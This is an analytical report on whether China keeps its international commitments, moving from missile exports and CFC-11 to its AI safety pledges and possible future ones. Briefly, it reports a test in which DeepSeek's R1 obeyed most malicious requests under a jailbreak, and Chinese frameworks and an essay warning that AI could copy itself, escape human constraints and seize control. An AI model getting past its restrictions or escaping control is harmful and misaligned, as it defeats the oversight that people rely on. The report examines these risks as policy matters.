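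But Beijing can't claim it didn't know about suppliers that Washington had named. In a leaked cable of November 2007, the State Department told its embassy to ask China to stop North Korean missile parts from passing through Beijing's airport on their way to Iran, and complained that earlier requests had not stopped similar shipments. The central government probably has as much control over an airport in the capital as it has anywhere. Chinese officials also linked restraint on missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan, which implies that they could restrain exports further if the US offered enough in return.

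China says that it opposes the spread of such weapons, enforces its own export laws and trades normally with countries such as Pakistan. It rejects the sanctions as "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington is applying American law to foreigners without authority from the UN. China has a point that the sanctions are imperfect evidence of violations, because one government imposes them, often based on secret intelligence, and American law can penalize sales that Chinese law allows. A second round of sanctions on a company may also concern shipments made before the first.

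No single explanation fits all the suppliers. It is plausible that Beijing could not stop a trader who had just set up a new front company. It is much less plausible that it could not stop a state-owned arms exporter, or a private trader who stayed in business years after Washington publicly identified him. Beijing could also have been unwilling to stop sales that it had not ordered. Officials may have seen little reason to put effort into stopping trade that helped a friendly country and annoyed the United States.

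### Telling incapacity from bad faith

Outsiders rarely see the orders that pass between Beijing and a local official, so they have to judge from conduct. Four signs are useful.

| Sign | CFC-11 | Missile technology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed once told | Investigations within weeks and a national campaign within about two months | Export rules 21 months after the 2000 promise; some named suppliers stayed active for years |
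| Who is punished | Producers and users, including a company head jailed in 2020 | Beijing has reported punishing some exporters but published few details |
| Whether outsiders can check | China reported to the treaty fund's committee | China offers no outside inspection and disputes American evidence |
| Whether the breach recurs | CFC-11 emissions fell, but scientists have raised questions about other gases | Washington has sanctioned some of the same suppliers repeatedly |

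A sign helps distinguish incapacity from bad faith only if it is more common under one than the other. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking the two equally likely, and believes that 80 per cent of incapable governments would respond quickly to an accusation, but that 40 per cent of those acting in bad faith would too, since a government caught cheating also has good reason to hurry. A quick response then makes incapacity twice as likely as bad faith, leaving a one-in-three chance that the government was cheating.

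Punishing officials is stronger evidence that Beijing is serious about enforcement than punishing businesspeople. A government can jail a foam maker without political risk, but punishing the officers who warned factories about inspections would change the incentives of other local officials. For missile exports, the equivalent would be dismissing a manager at a state arms company.

A government with something to hide risks exposure if it admits outsiders, so admitting them is a good sign. China accepted some outside scrutiny over CFC-11. In 2019 it agreed to report back on its enforcement to the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, China also agreed to consider the committee's suggestion that it hire a non-governmental consultant to study what had led to the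 illegal production. Refusal is a weaker sign, because a government may keep inspectors out to protect unrelated secrets.

Recurrence is probably the most informative of the four, provided one checks who is repeating the breach. If the same offender is still trading under the same name after a specific warning, that suggests the state isn't trying to stop it, whereas new offenders suggest that the state can't keep up. Yang notes that scientists detected rising levels of two other gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, in 2023 and 2024, which again raised suspicions of illegal emissions in China. If those suspicions are right, the emissions point more to continued weak policing of the chemical industry than to a decision to cheat on CFC-11.

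The number of companies also matters. Beijing could plausibly lose track of a few foam makers among thousands, but it would be hard to believe it had lost track of one of a dozen leading AI developers.

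## How well does each explanation account for eight past commitments?

Weak control over firms explains the CFC-11 emissions well, and core interests explain why China rejected the South China Sea award. But each explanation looks strongest on the case used to illustrate it, so it is fairer to test all six on the same eight commitments.

### Forty-eight forecasts

The table below does this for eight commitments. The coding is the author's own illustration, not a finding from the literature, and another coder would disagree with some of it. Each entry is the forecast an observer could have made when China took on the commitment, using one simple rule per explanation:

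- Core interest: expect a breach if the commitment limits party rule, national security, sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- Outside judge: expect compliance only if the commitment is legally binding and an outside body can rule on a breach.
- Power shift: expect a breach if a stronger China would probably gain by dropping the commitment while it was still in force.
- Cost abroad: expect compliance if other governments would probably detect a breach and could make China pay for it.
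- Politics at home: expect a breach if keeping the commitment would hurt the leadership at home.
- Control: expect a breach if compliance depends on many firms, officials or units that Beijing cannot easily supervise.

The climate row covers only the 2009 pledge on carbon intensity, because later climate pledges are not yet due. A tick marks a correct forecast.

| Commitment | Core interest | Outside judge | Power shift | Cost abroad | Politics at home | Control | What happened |
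|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rulings (2001) | Keep ✓ | Keep ✓ | Break | Keep ✓ | Keep ✓ | Keep ✓ | Kept |
| Phase One purchases (2020) | Keep | Break ✓ | Keep | Keep | Keep | Break ✓ | Broken |
| South China Sea award (1996) | Break ✓ | Keep | Break ✓ | Break ✓ | Break ✓ | Keep | Broken |
| Joint Declaration (1984) | Break ✓ | Break ✓ | Break ✓ | Keep | Keep | Keep | Broken |
| Cyber pledge (2015) | Keep | Break ✓ | Break ✓ | Keep | Break ✓ | Break ✓ | Broken |
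| Nuclear test ban (1996) | Break | Break | Break | Keep ✓ | Keep ✓ | Keep ✓ | Kept |
| CFC-11 ban (1991) | Keep | Break ✓ | Keep | Break ✓ | Keep | Break ✓ | Broken |
| Climate pledge (2009) | Keep ✓ | Break | Keep ✓ | Break | Keep ✓ | Break | Kept |
| Correct out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | |

Several entries were close calls. Beijing published no authoritative list of core interests until 2009, so for older commitments the rule relies on principles Beijing was already stating, such as territorial integrity. The Joint Declaration counts as good politics at home because recovering Hong Kong was a nationalist triumph in 1984. Phase One does too, because it eased the trade war while requiring little change to Beijing's industrial policies. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts thought Chinese negotiators had pushed most industrial policy issues into future talks.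 The control explanation predicts a likely breach of Phase One because 58 per cent of the promised increase was in manufactured goods and services, where many of the buyers are private companies and travelers. The cyber pledge counts as broken because of American charges that no court has tested.

The explanations based on an outside judge, politics at home and control are each right about five of the eight commitments, and the other three are each right about four. That is a poor result, since five of the eight commitments ended in a breach and always forecasting a breach would also have been right five times.

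The explanations predict outcomes only slightly better than guessing. Of the table's 23 forecasts of a breach, 16 (70 per cent) came true, as did 11 (44 per cent) of its 25 forecasts of compliance. Random guesses would have been right about 63 per cent of the time for breaches and 38 per cent for compliance. Domestic politics was the most reliable predictor of breaches, since it predicted only two and both happened.

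### Changing two codings

Whether China has kept its test-ban commitment is open to dispute. The United States has accused it of secret testing. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis by Rombach and Wirth from a German foreign-policy institute, treats the accusation as unconfirmed but considers such testing a violation if it took place.

The WTO coding is debatable for a different reason. The table allows only two outcomes, but CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* calls China's compliance with rulings mixed. Zhou, by contrast, finds only one major failure among 27 completed matters.

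| Explanation | Original coding | Test ban broken | WTO rulings broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core interest | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Outside judge | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Power shift | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost abroad | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Politics at home | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Control | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Always forecasting a breach | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If China did test a nuclear weapon in 2020, the "outside judge" explanation ranks first on its own. If the WTO rulings also count as broken, "power shift" moves from joint last to first, while "politics at home" and "control" fall from joint first to near the bottom. Because two changes can overturn the ranking, it is no basis for preferring one explanation to another.

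The results change partly because explanations that often predict a breach gain whenever a coder adds one. Some of the coding changes are also more plausible than others. Nobody outside the two governments can yet say what happened at Lop Nur. Coding the WTO rulings as broken requires giving more weight to repeated breaches and compliance only on paper than to the many measures that China did drop.

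Some official disputes don't affect the coding. USTR says China appears not to have lived up to Phase One, and China's commerce ministry firmly rejects this (Wang 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). The two governments may disagree about intellectual property, but the table covers only the purchase commitments, and trade figures show whether China met those.

### Which cases tell the explanations apart

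China's record on WTO rulings fits every explanation except power shift, so it does little to help choose among the other five. Those explanations overlap here because, as Zhou found, complying usually suited Beijing's own plans.

The South China Sea award is more informative because the core-interest and outside-judge explanations predict opposite outcomes. China had agreed in advance to a binding ruling but refused to accept it, as the core-interest explanation predicts. The CFC-11 case distinguishes weak government control from domestic politics, because Chinese factories used the gas in foam even though the leadership had no reason to want it there.

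Three explanations predict that China would break the test ban (core interests, the lack of a judge and China's growing power), and three predict that it would comply (costs abroad, politics at home and control). Learning what happened at Lop Nur would therefore help forecasters decide between them more than another WTO ruling would.

Of the six explanations, only outside judge and control fit the Phase One trade deal. That fit is weak evidence for them, because the pandemic and impossible targets explain much of the shortfall, and none of the six covers those causes.

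Two pairs of commitments have identical forecasts but different outcomes. The Joint Declaration has the same six entries as the test ban, and CFC-11 has the same six as the climate pledge. Any rule for combining the entries will therefore get at least one commitment in each pair wrong, and so at most six of the eight right. Something outside the table must explain the differences.

The 2019 protests are the obvious candidate for Hong Kong, because they greatly raised what Beijing stood to gain from a breach. Nothing comparable happened to the test ban, unless China secretly broke it. The 2009 climate pledge was easier to keep than the CFC-11 ban partly because it set a national average. If one province burned too much coal, progress elsewhere could make up for it, but a single factory making CFC-11 broke the ban. The climate pledge may also have required little beyond what China would have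 done anyway.

### How scholars combine the explanations

Counting correct forecasts treats the six explanations as separate and equally important. Scholars who combine the explanations usually treat one variable as determining how much the others matter.

In Foot and Walter's account, fit with domestic norms matters most when salience is high, while legitimacy and the ranking of states by power matter more when it is low.

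Legal form has no special place in this scheme. In the Xia and colleagues exchange, Miles Kahler was surprised by the finding that obligation and enforcement mechanisms made little difference to Chinese or American policy. Foot and Walter reply that outside enforcement is unlikely to be decisive for great powers. The table's score for the outside judge explanation is weak evidence against Foot and Walter, because only two of the eight commitments had a judge, and China obeyed one and defied the other. The explanation's other four points came from predicting a breach wherever there was no judge.

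Weiss and Wallace instead classify each issue by how central it is to party rule and how much groups in China differ over it. This gives four combinations, shown here with Weiss and Wallace's own examples.

| | Low heterogeneity | High heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| High centrality | Taiwan. Beijing resists foreign pressure, and acts alone or tries to change the rules | Climate change and control of the internet. Agreement is possible, but bargaining is hard and enforcement partial |
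| Low centrality | Peacekeeping and most UN business. Beijing is readier to go along with existing practice | Limits on missile and weapons exports. Beijing cooperates, but groups within China undermine the result |

When groups disagree, Beijing often has to compensate the losers. For example, exporters fought a rise in the currency, and the leadership placated them with subsidies and other favors. Low heterogeneity, or little disagreement among groups, does not always make agreement easier, because it can also mean that one group cares intensely and nobody else cares. Weiss and Wallace put China's refusal to join the landmine ban treaty in this category because the army wanted to keep using landmines.

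Issues can also move between cells. During the talks on joining the WTO, China's telecommunications industry wanted protection from foreign competitors. Officials argued that foreign internet providers would spread propaganda and help dissidents, which turned a commercial interest into a matter of party rule. The industry won more protection than many others. A forecaster who classified telecommunications only by its commercial importance would have put it in the wrong cell.

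The eight commitments fit the four cells roughly as follows, although this placement is again the author's and comes after the outcomes.

- High centrality, low heterogeneity: the South China Sea award and the Joint Declaration, both broken. (Opinion in Hong Kong itself was deeply divided, but few people on the mainland openly opposed Beijing's policy.)
- High centrality, high heterogeneity: the WTO rulings and the climate pledge, both kept, and Phase One and the cyber pledge, both broken.
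- Low centrality, low heterogeneity: the test ban, kept as far as anyone has established.
- Low centrality, high heterogeneity: CFC-11, which firms went on using despite the ban.

This arrangement distinguishes the commitments within both pairs that the six yes-or-no rules could not tell apart. CFC-11 and the climate pledge both depended on thousands of firms, but coal mattered far more to party rule, so the leadership gave it more attention. The arrangement is weakest where both variables are high. Four of the eight commitments fall in that cell, two kept and two broken, and the prediction there, "partial enforcement", fits nearly any result.

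### Where the two schemes predict differently

The schemes agree on many issues. Foot, for instance, classes protecting people from abuse by their own governments as highly salient for China, because it concerns both sovereignty and the relationship between state and society. Weiss and Wallace would also expect resistance, because the issue is central to party rule.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about CFC-11. Few people's lives depend on which gas goes into insulating foam, so salience is low. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries money and extra time, which made it look fair, and it had little effect on the balance of power. Foot and Walter's scheme therefore points to compliance. Weiss and Wallace's correctly points to failure in carrying out the ban, because the firms' interests differed from Beijing's.

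Kahler had raised a similar problem with Foot and Walter's work. China carried out rules slowly and partially in several fields, and Kahler suspected that people at the top met non-compliance "with a wink". Foot and Walter answer that American regulators did much the same when they tolerated extensive avoidance of capital rules by large banks before the 2008 financial crisis. That is a fair defence of China's record relative to America's, but it doesn't help forecast whether Chinese factories will obey the rules.

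The schemes also differ on territory, where China's consistent avoidance of international courts fits Weiss and Wallace better than Foot and Walter.

Another way to test the two explanations is to look at a rule that helps the United States without affecting the party's position. Weiss and Wallace would expect China to go along with it, while Foot and Walter would expect China to weigh the effect on its international rank. The test ban comes closest to such a rule, since it left Chinese warhead designers with far less data than American ones, but neither explanation gives a firm prediction for it. In Foot and Walter's account, the treaty's wide support favored going along with it, but its effect on the balance of power did not. In Weiss and Wallace's, weapons scientists might have blocked the ban, as the army blocked the landmine treaty.

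Weiss and Wallace therefore do better on these cases. Foot and Walter's scheme is still useful because negotiators can change how fair a rule looks more easily than how much it matters to the party.

### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to test six explanations, let alone combinations of them. These eight are also famous partly because several went wrong, so the share of breaches can't show how often China breaks its commitments in general. The variables overlap with those of other theories, as Foot and Walter accept about theirs. If Messingschlager is right that China tries to keep disputes away from bodies that can issue binding decisions, the absence of a judge may simply reflect Beijing's interests. The results also depend on when the commitments are scored. At the end of 2016, an observer could have counted six of the then seven commitments as kept. Hong Kong's autonomy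 was mostly intact despite the disappearance of Lee Bo, commercial hacking had fallen, and nobody had noticed the CFC-11. Secrecy adds to the problem because, as Kahler points out, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether Chinese officials have really accepted a rule.

### The order in which to ask the questions

Someone judging a Chinese pledge should first check its depth, because a pledge to continue existing policy will probably hold whatever the answers to the other questions. For a more demanding pledge, one simple rule is to forecast a breach if the pledge affects a core interest, hurts the leadership at home or depends on people Beijing cannot easily supervise. That rule gets six of the eight cases right, the most that any rule based on these codings could. But it comes from the same eight cases, and the WTO rulings are the only case for which it forecasts compliance. The questions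 below are therefore ordered mainly by how their answers depend on one another.

1. Does any clause touch a core interest? Published texts make this fairly quick to check, and a yes reduces the value of everything that follows. In the South China Sea, a binding treaty and a panel of judges made little difference.
2. Does keeping the pledge help or hurt the leadership at home? The answer shows whether Beijing is likely to want to comply. It can also correct the core-interest answer, since joining the WTO affected development but served it. Kahler's reading of Foot and Walter's cases is that China and the United States both complied best where international rules matched political incentives at home.
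3. Can Beijing make the people concerned comply? This matters most when the leadership wants the pledge to work. If it does not, better inspection by Chinese officials will change little.
4. Who can rule on a breach? Judges are most useful when Beijing is tempted to break a pledge but not determined to. The question comes before the one about costs because other governments will rarely agree on a penalty until someone has established what happened.
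5. What would a breach cost China abroad? The judge of a pledge should name the governments that would act, what they could withhold and whether they have already withdrawn it for other reasons.
6. Will the balance of power shift while the pledge lasts? This comes last because it means asking the other questions again for a later date. For Hong Kong, the answers about costs abroad and politics at home had both changed between 1984 and 2020.

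## What has China promised on AI, and what has come of it?

China's government has made four commitments on AI risk since 2023, and an American official says Xi Jinping agreed to a fifth in November 2026. All five are political statements, and none lets an outside body check whether China complies.

| Date | Undertaking | Form | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: work together on the risks of the most capable AI | Joint text of 28 countries and the EU | China attended later summits but signed only some of their texts |
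| 15 November 2023 | Set up government talks on AI with the United States | Agreement between Xi and Biden | One meeting, in May 2024 |
| 16 November 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Matching accounts of a Xi–Biden meeting | Outsiders cannot tell |
| 26 September 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | Each government's own list of summit results | Neither government has published rules for the channel |
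| 19 November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | An American official's television interview | China has not confirmed it in writing |

### Bletchley and Geneva

In November 2023, China signed a declaration with the United States and others at the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. The signatories recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said that unintended problems in controlling the models could cause such harm, and that the companies building them had a particularly strong responsibility to test them.

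The governments themselves promised much less. They resolved to identify shared risks, develop their own policies, support research and meet again. The declaration had almost no depth, because a country could do all this by attending meetings and carrying on as before.

China did attend, but at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it did not sign the ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks. It signed the broader statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. This is what Downs and colleagues would expect, since China joined the texts that committed it to little, although two summits are weak evidence.

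At a summit in California in 2023, Xi and Biden agreed to set up government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). Delegations met in Geneva the following May. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries then went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

China does not seem mostly to blame for that gap. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. That doesn't explain why there was no second meeting in the eight months before Biden left office. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. There is no evidence that it did the same to the AI talks, but the episode shows how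 easily either government can stop a dialogue over an unrelated dispute.

The two sides may also have wanted different things from Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a matter of national security and technology. If that is right, China's continued attendance is better evidence of its interest in stable relations with the United States than of how seriously it takes AI risk.

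### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before their new dialogue.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is narrow. A military could let AI interpret radar warnings, choose targets and recommend a launch, and still comply if an officer gave the final order a few seconds later. The promise also required little change from either country. The United States had already adopted a policy of human control in 2022, and nobody has produced evidence that China planned to let a computer decide.

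The promise still had some value. An American official had publicly urged China and Russia in May 2024 to make such a statement, and China now has. But nobody outside the Chinese military can see how its command system works, so the promise could fail without anyone knowing until a crisis.

### The September 2026 agreement

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first exchange took place in New York in September, around a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's foreign ministry led its side at the earlier talks in Geneva, but the New York talks took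 place during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), which could expose them to disputes over tariffs and chips.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. The result on AI is the seventh of eight items in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), just above the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. It contains three undertakings:

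- to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"
- to hold the next exchange in November 2026
- to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"

The White House published its own version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, except that the American version says "by November" instead of "in November" and "super intelligence" instead of "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list never uses the term. The difference could matter because an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary chatbot could argue that no super intelligence was involved.

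Neither version defines an incident or obliges either country to report one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing could tell nobody without violating the text, even though its silence would defeat the purpose of the channel.

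The two governments can at least easily check whether the promises they did make are kept. Each knows whether the other came to the November exchange and whether anyone answers when it calls.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning. The differences could affect how the agreement applies to, for example, a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after a general has ordered an attack.

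- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The swarm would break this rule, because no human approves each target.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Whether the swarm complies depends on whether each strike counts as a major action.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The swarm complies, because the general ordered the attack.

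The third version would require almost no change, since no government is known to let software start a major operation. The first version would rule out weapons that both countries are working towards.

China's account does not contain any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's statement rather than an agreement between the two leaders, probably deliberately, since it uses the word "agreed" about an action plan for relations in general. It also doesn't mention guardrails, although BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on some.

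Neither government mentioned the military agreement in any written statement after the talks. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. China has therefore made no public commitment on this subject so far.

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but Trump had given a doubtful account of China's position only two months earlier. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Roytburg. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that Xi was open to setting limits. The two leaders disagreed in public again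 in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

China also has reason to keep any military promise vague. In 2022 it told a UN conference that it favored banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as systems that kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped once started and can change their own behavior beyond what humans expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a conference in Spain endorsed a declaration on military AI that included human responsibility for weapons, but China and the United States declined.

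### What companies have promised

Chinese companies have also made safety pledges. These do not bind the Chinese government, so a company that breaks one does not put China in breach. But the government would depend largely on the same companies to keep any pledge it made on AI testing.

#### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to set out the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

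Zhipu missed the deadline. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, keeps a list of companies that have published such frameworks. By December 2025 the list had 12 companies, none of them Chinese. France's Mistral, another signatory, was also missing, but the large American developers that signed had all published something.

#### The 17 companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the government. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to:

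- give a team responsibility for managing safety risks
- test their models, including by having testers attack them
- protect their data and infrastructure
- be more open about how their models work
- support research on AI safety

Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop. In July 2025, the alliance issued a revised version that also covered international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models.

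Outsiders can mostly judge only the promise about openness, because the companies could have kept several of the others without telling anyone. They have done poorly on openness, though with some improvement. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it described the model's abilities in detail but published very little about its safety. It added a safety evaluation that September, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the model. In the evaluation, DeepSeek acknowledged that open models like R1 are more vulnerable to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

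In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The testers work for a rival government, but anyone can download R1 and repeat the test. The result does not show that DeepSeek broke its pledge, because the company promised to test its models, not to reach a particular score.

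#### How foreign companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. No company scored higher than C+ in its December 2025 index. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the D range, but so did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The index relies heavily on what companies publish. This puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because they are less used to publishing their internal policies and they answer to regulators in private.

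Companies that publish a framework don't always follow it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the usual safety report until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote such frameworks, dropped its promise to halt training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on.

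Foreign developers have therefore done clearly better than Chinese ones at publishing promises, but only somewhat better at keeping them. Meta and xAI are also fairer comparisons than the most careful American companies for judging whether Chinese developers' silence is peculiar to China.

### What Chinese officials say the danger is

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the danger of losing control of AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for it to be "safe, reliable and controllable". In July 2026 he devoted part of a speech to loss of control.

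The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), says that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A revised version in September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control and to the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 issued another safety framework in September 2026. These frameworks are guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

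In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

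Some of this talk helps Beijing whether or not its leaders believe it. Roytburg points out that Xi's remarks in Washington let China look like the responsible power while Trump rejected regulation. In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization appeals to developing countries that fear American control of the technology. Xi also wanted looser American limits on chip sales.

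Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for the essay in *Qiushi*, whose main readers are party officials. If the leadership saw the danger only as a talking point for foreigners, it would have little reason to warn its own officials about it. TC260's first warning also came before the Trump–Xi talks. So at least some of the concern is probably real, though it is harder to say how much it affects policy.

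### What "safety" means in Chinese

Translators can render the Chinese word *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". The China Media Project, a research group that studies official Chinese media, argues that the party uses the word mainly to mean political security, which is the protection of party rule. If so, a Chinese official who promises "AI safety" is thinking first about what chatbots tell Chinese citizens, even though foreigners take it as a promise about dangerous models.

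The rules that companies actually have to satisfy support this argument. In February 2024 TC260 published requirements for testing chatbots and similar services, which regulators use when deciding whether to let a service open to the public. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups:

1. content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system
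2. discrimination
3. commercial wrongdoing, such as theft of trade secrets
4. violations of people's rights, such as their privacy
5. inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine

Political content is listed first among the 31 risks, and the list does not include a model escaping human control. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

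"Controllable" is ambiguous too. At the Politburo meeting where Xi called for controllable AI, he also called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that foreigners cannot cut off. A promise to keep AI under control could therefore mean control by humans, by the party or by China.

But the China Media Project's argument does not fit TC260's frameworks, which describe a model copying itself and seizing control from humans. Those descriptions cannot be coded references to censorship. The English word "security" is just as broad, and American officials who use it about AI may mean anything from stolen chips to biological weapons. It seems more likely that *anquan* covers both political and technical risks, and that Beijing has so far built enforcement mostly around the political ones. Officials already had a large censorship system to extend to chatbots, while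 scientists everywhere are still working out how to test for loss of control.

The government's targets suggest that it puts growth ahead of both the risks of advanced models and the research needed to manage them. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through the economy. It sets targets for the use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan also includes instructions for officials to deal with problems such as invented answers and biased algorithms, but no numerical targets for doing so. As with pollution, local officials are likely to concentrate on what their superiors can measure.

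Beijing may be sincerely concerned about AI risk even though it puts growth first, as Washington does. But that priority suggests that concern alone will not slow a Chinese company down. A rule that kept a profitable model off the market because it had failed a test for loss of control or for help with weapons would be better evidence that Beijing will act on its concern. Other governments would also learn more from a pledge that named those dangers than from another promise of "AI safety", which Beijing could meet by censoring chatbots.

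## Which explanations would five AI pledges bring into play?

China's existing AI pledges ask for so little that they are a poor guide to how it would treat an expensive one. But a forecaster can put the six questions to pledges that China has not yet made. Here are five, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Humans, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons.
2. Each government promptly tells the other about serious AI incidents on its territory.
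3. Companies test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.
4. Companies do not publish the weights of dangerous models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or alter it.)
5. Neither country trains systems more capable than an agreed limit.

In the starting case, each pledge is a joint political statement by China and the United States, and no outside body judges compliance. The odds below are the author's judgment of how likely China would be to comply for five years after signing. They need wide margins of error because the six explanations predicted China's record on past commitments little better than guessing would.

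### What the party wants from AI

AI is not on the official lists of core interests, but party and government documents tie it to economic development, national security and political control, which are. The government's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the benefits, ahead of security and growth, according to the China Media Project. At a Politburo study session in 2018, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic lever" in the global technology race.

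Later texts pair growth with control. China's 2023 rules on generative AI give "equal emphasis" to development and security, as Graham Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi first praised openness and innovation, then called for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

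The grade therefore depends on the clause. Under the earlier scheme, a rule about testing commercial chatbots would be "development only", while a rule letting foreign inspectors into an army data center would be "covered".

### The gap with the United States

How far China trails the United States in AI affects what it could gain by breaking a pledge, but estimates of the gap differ widely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind because it had only 5 per cent of America's computing power (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

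The first figure compares existing models, while Liang was talking about the computing power needed to build the next generation. China could be close behind on today's models and still fall further back.

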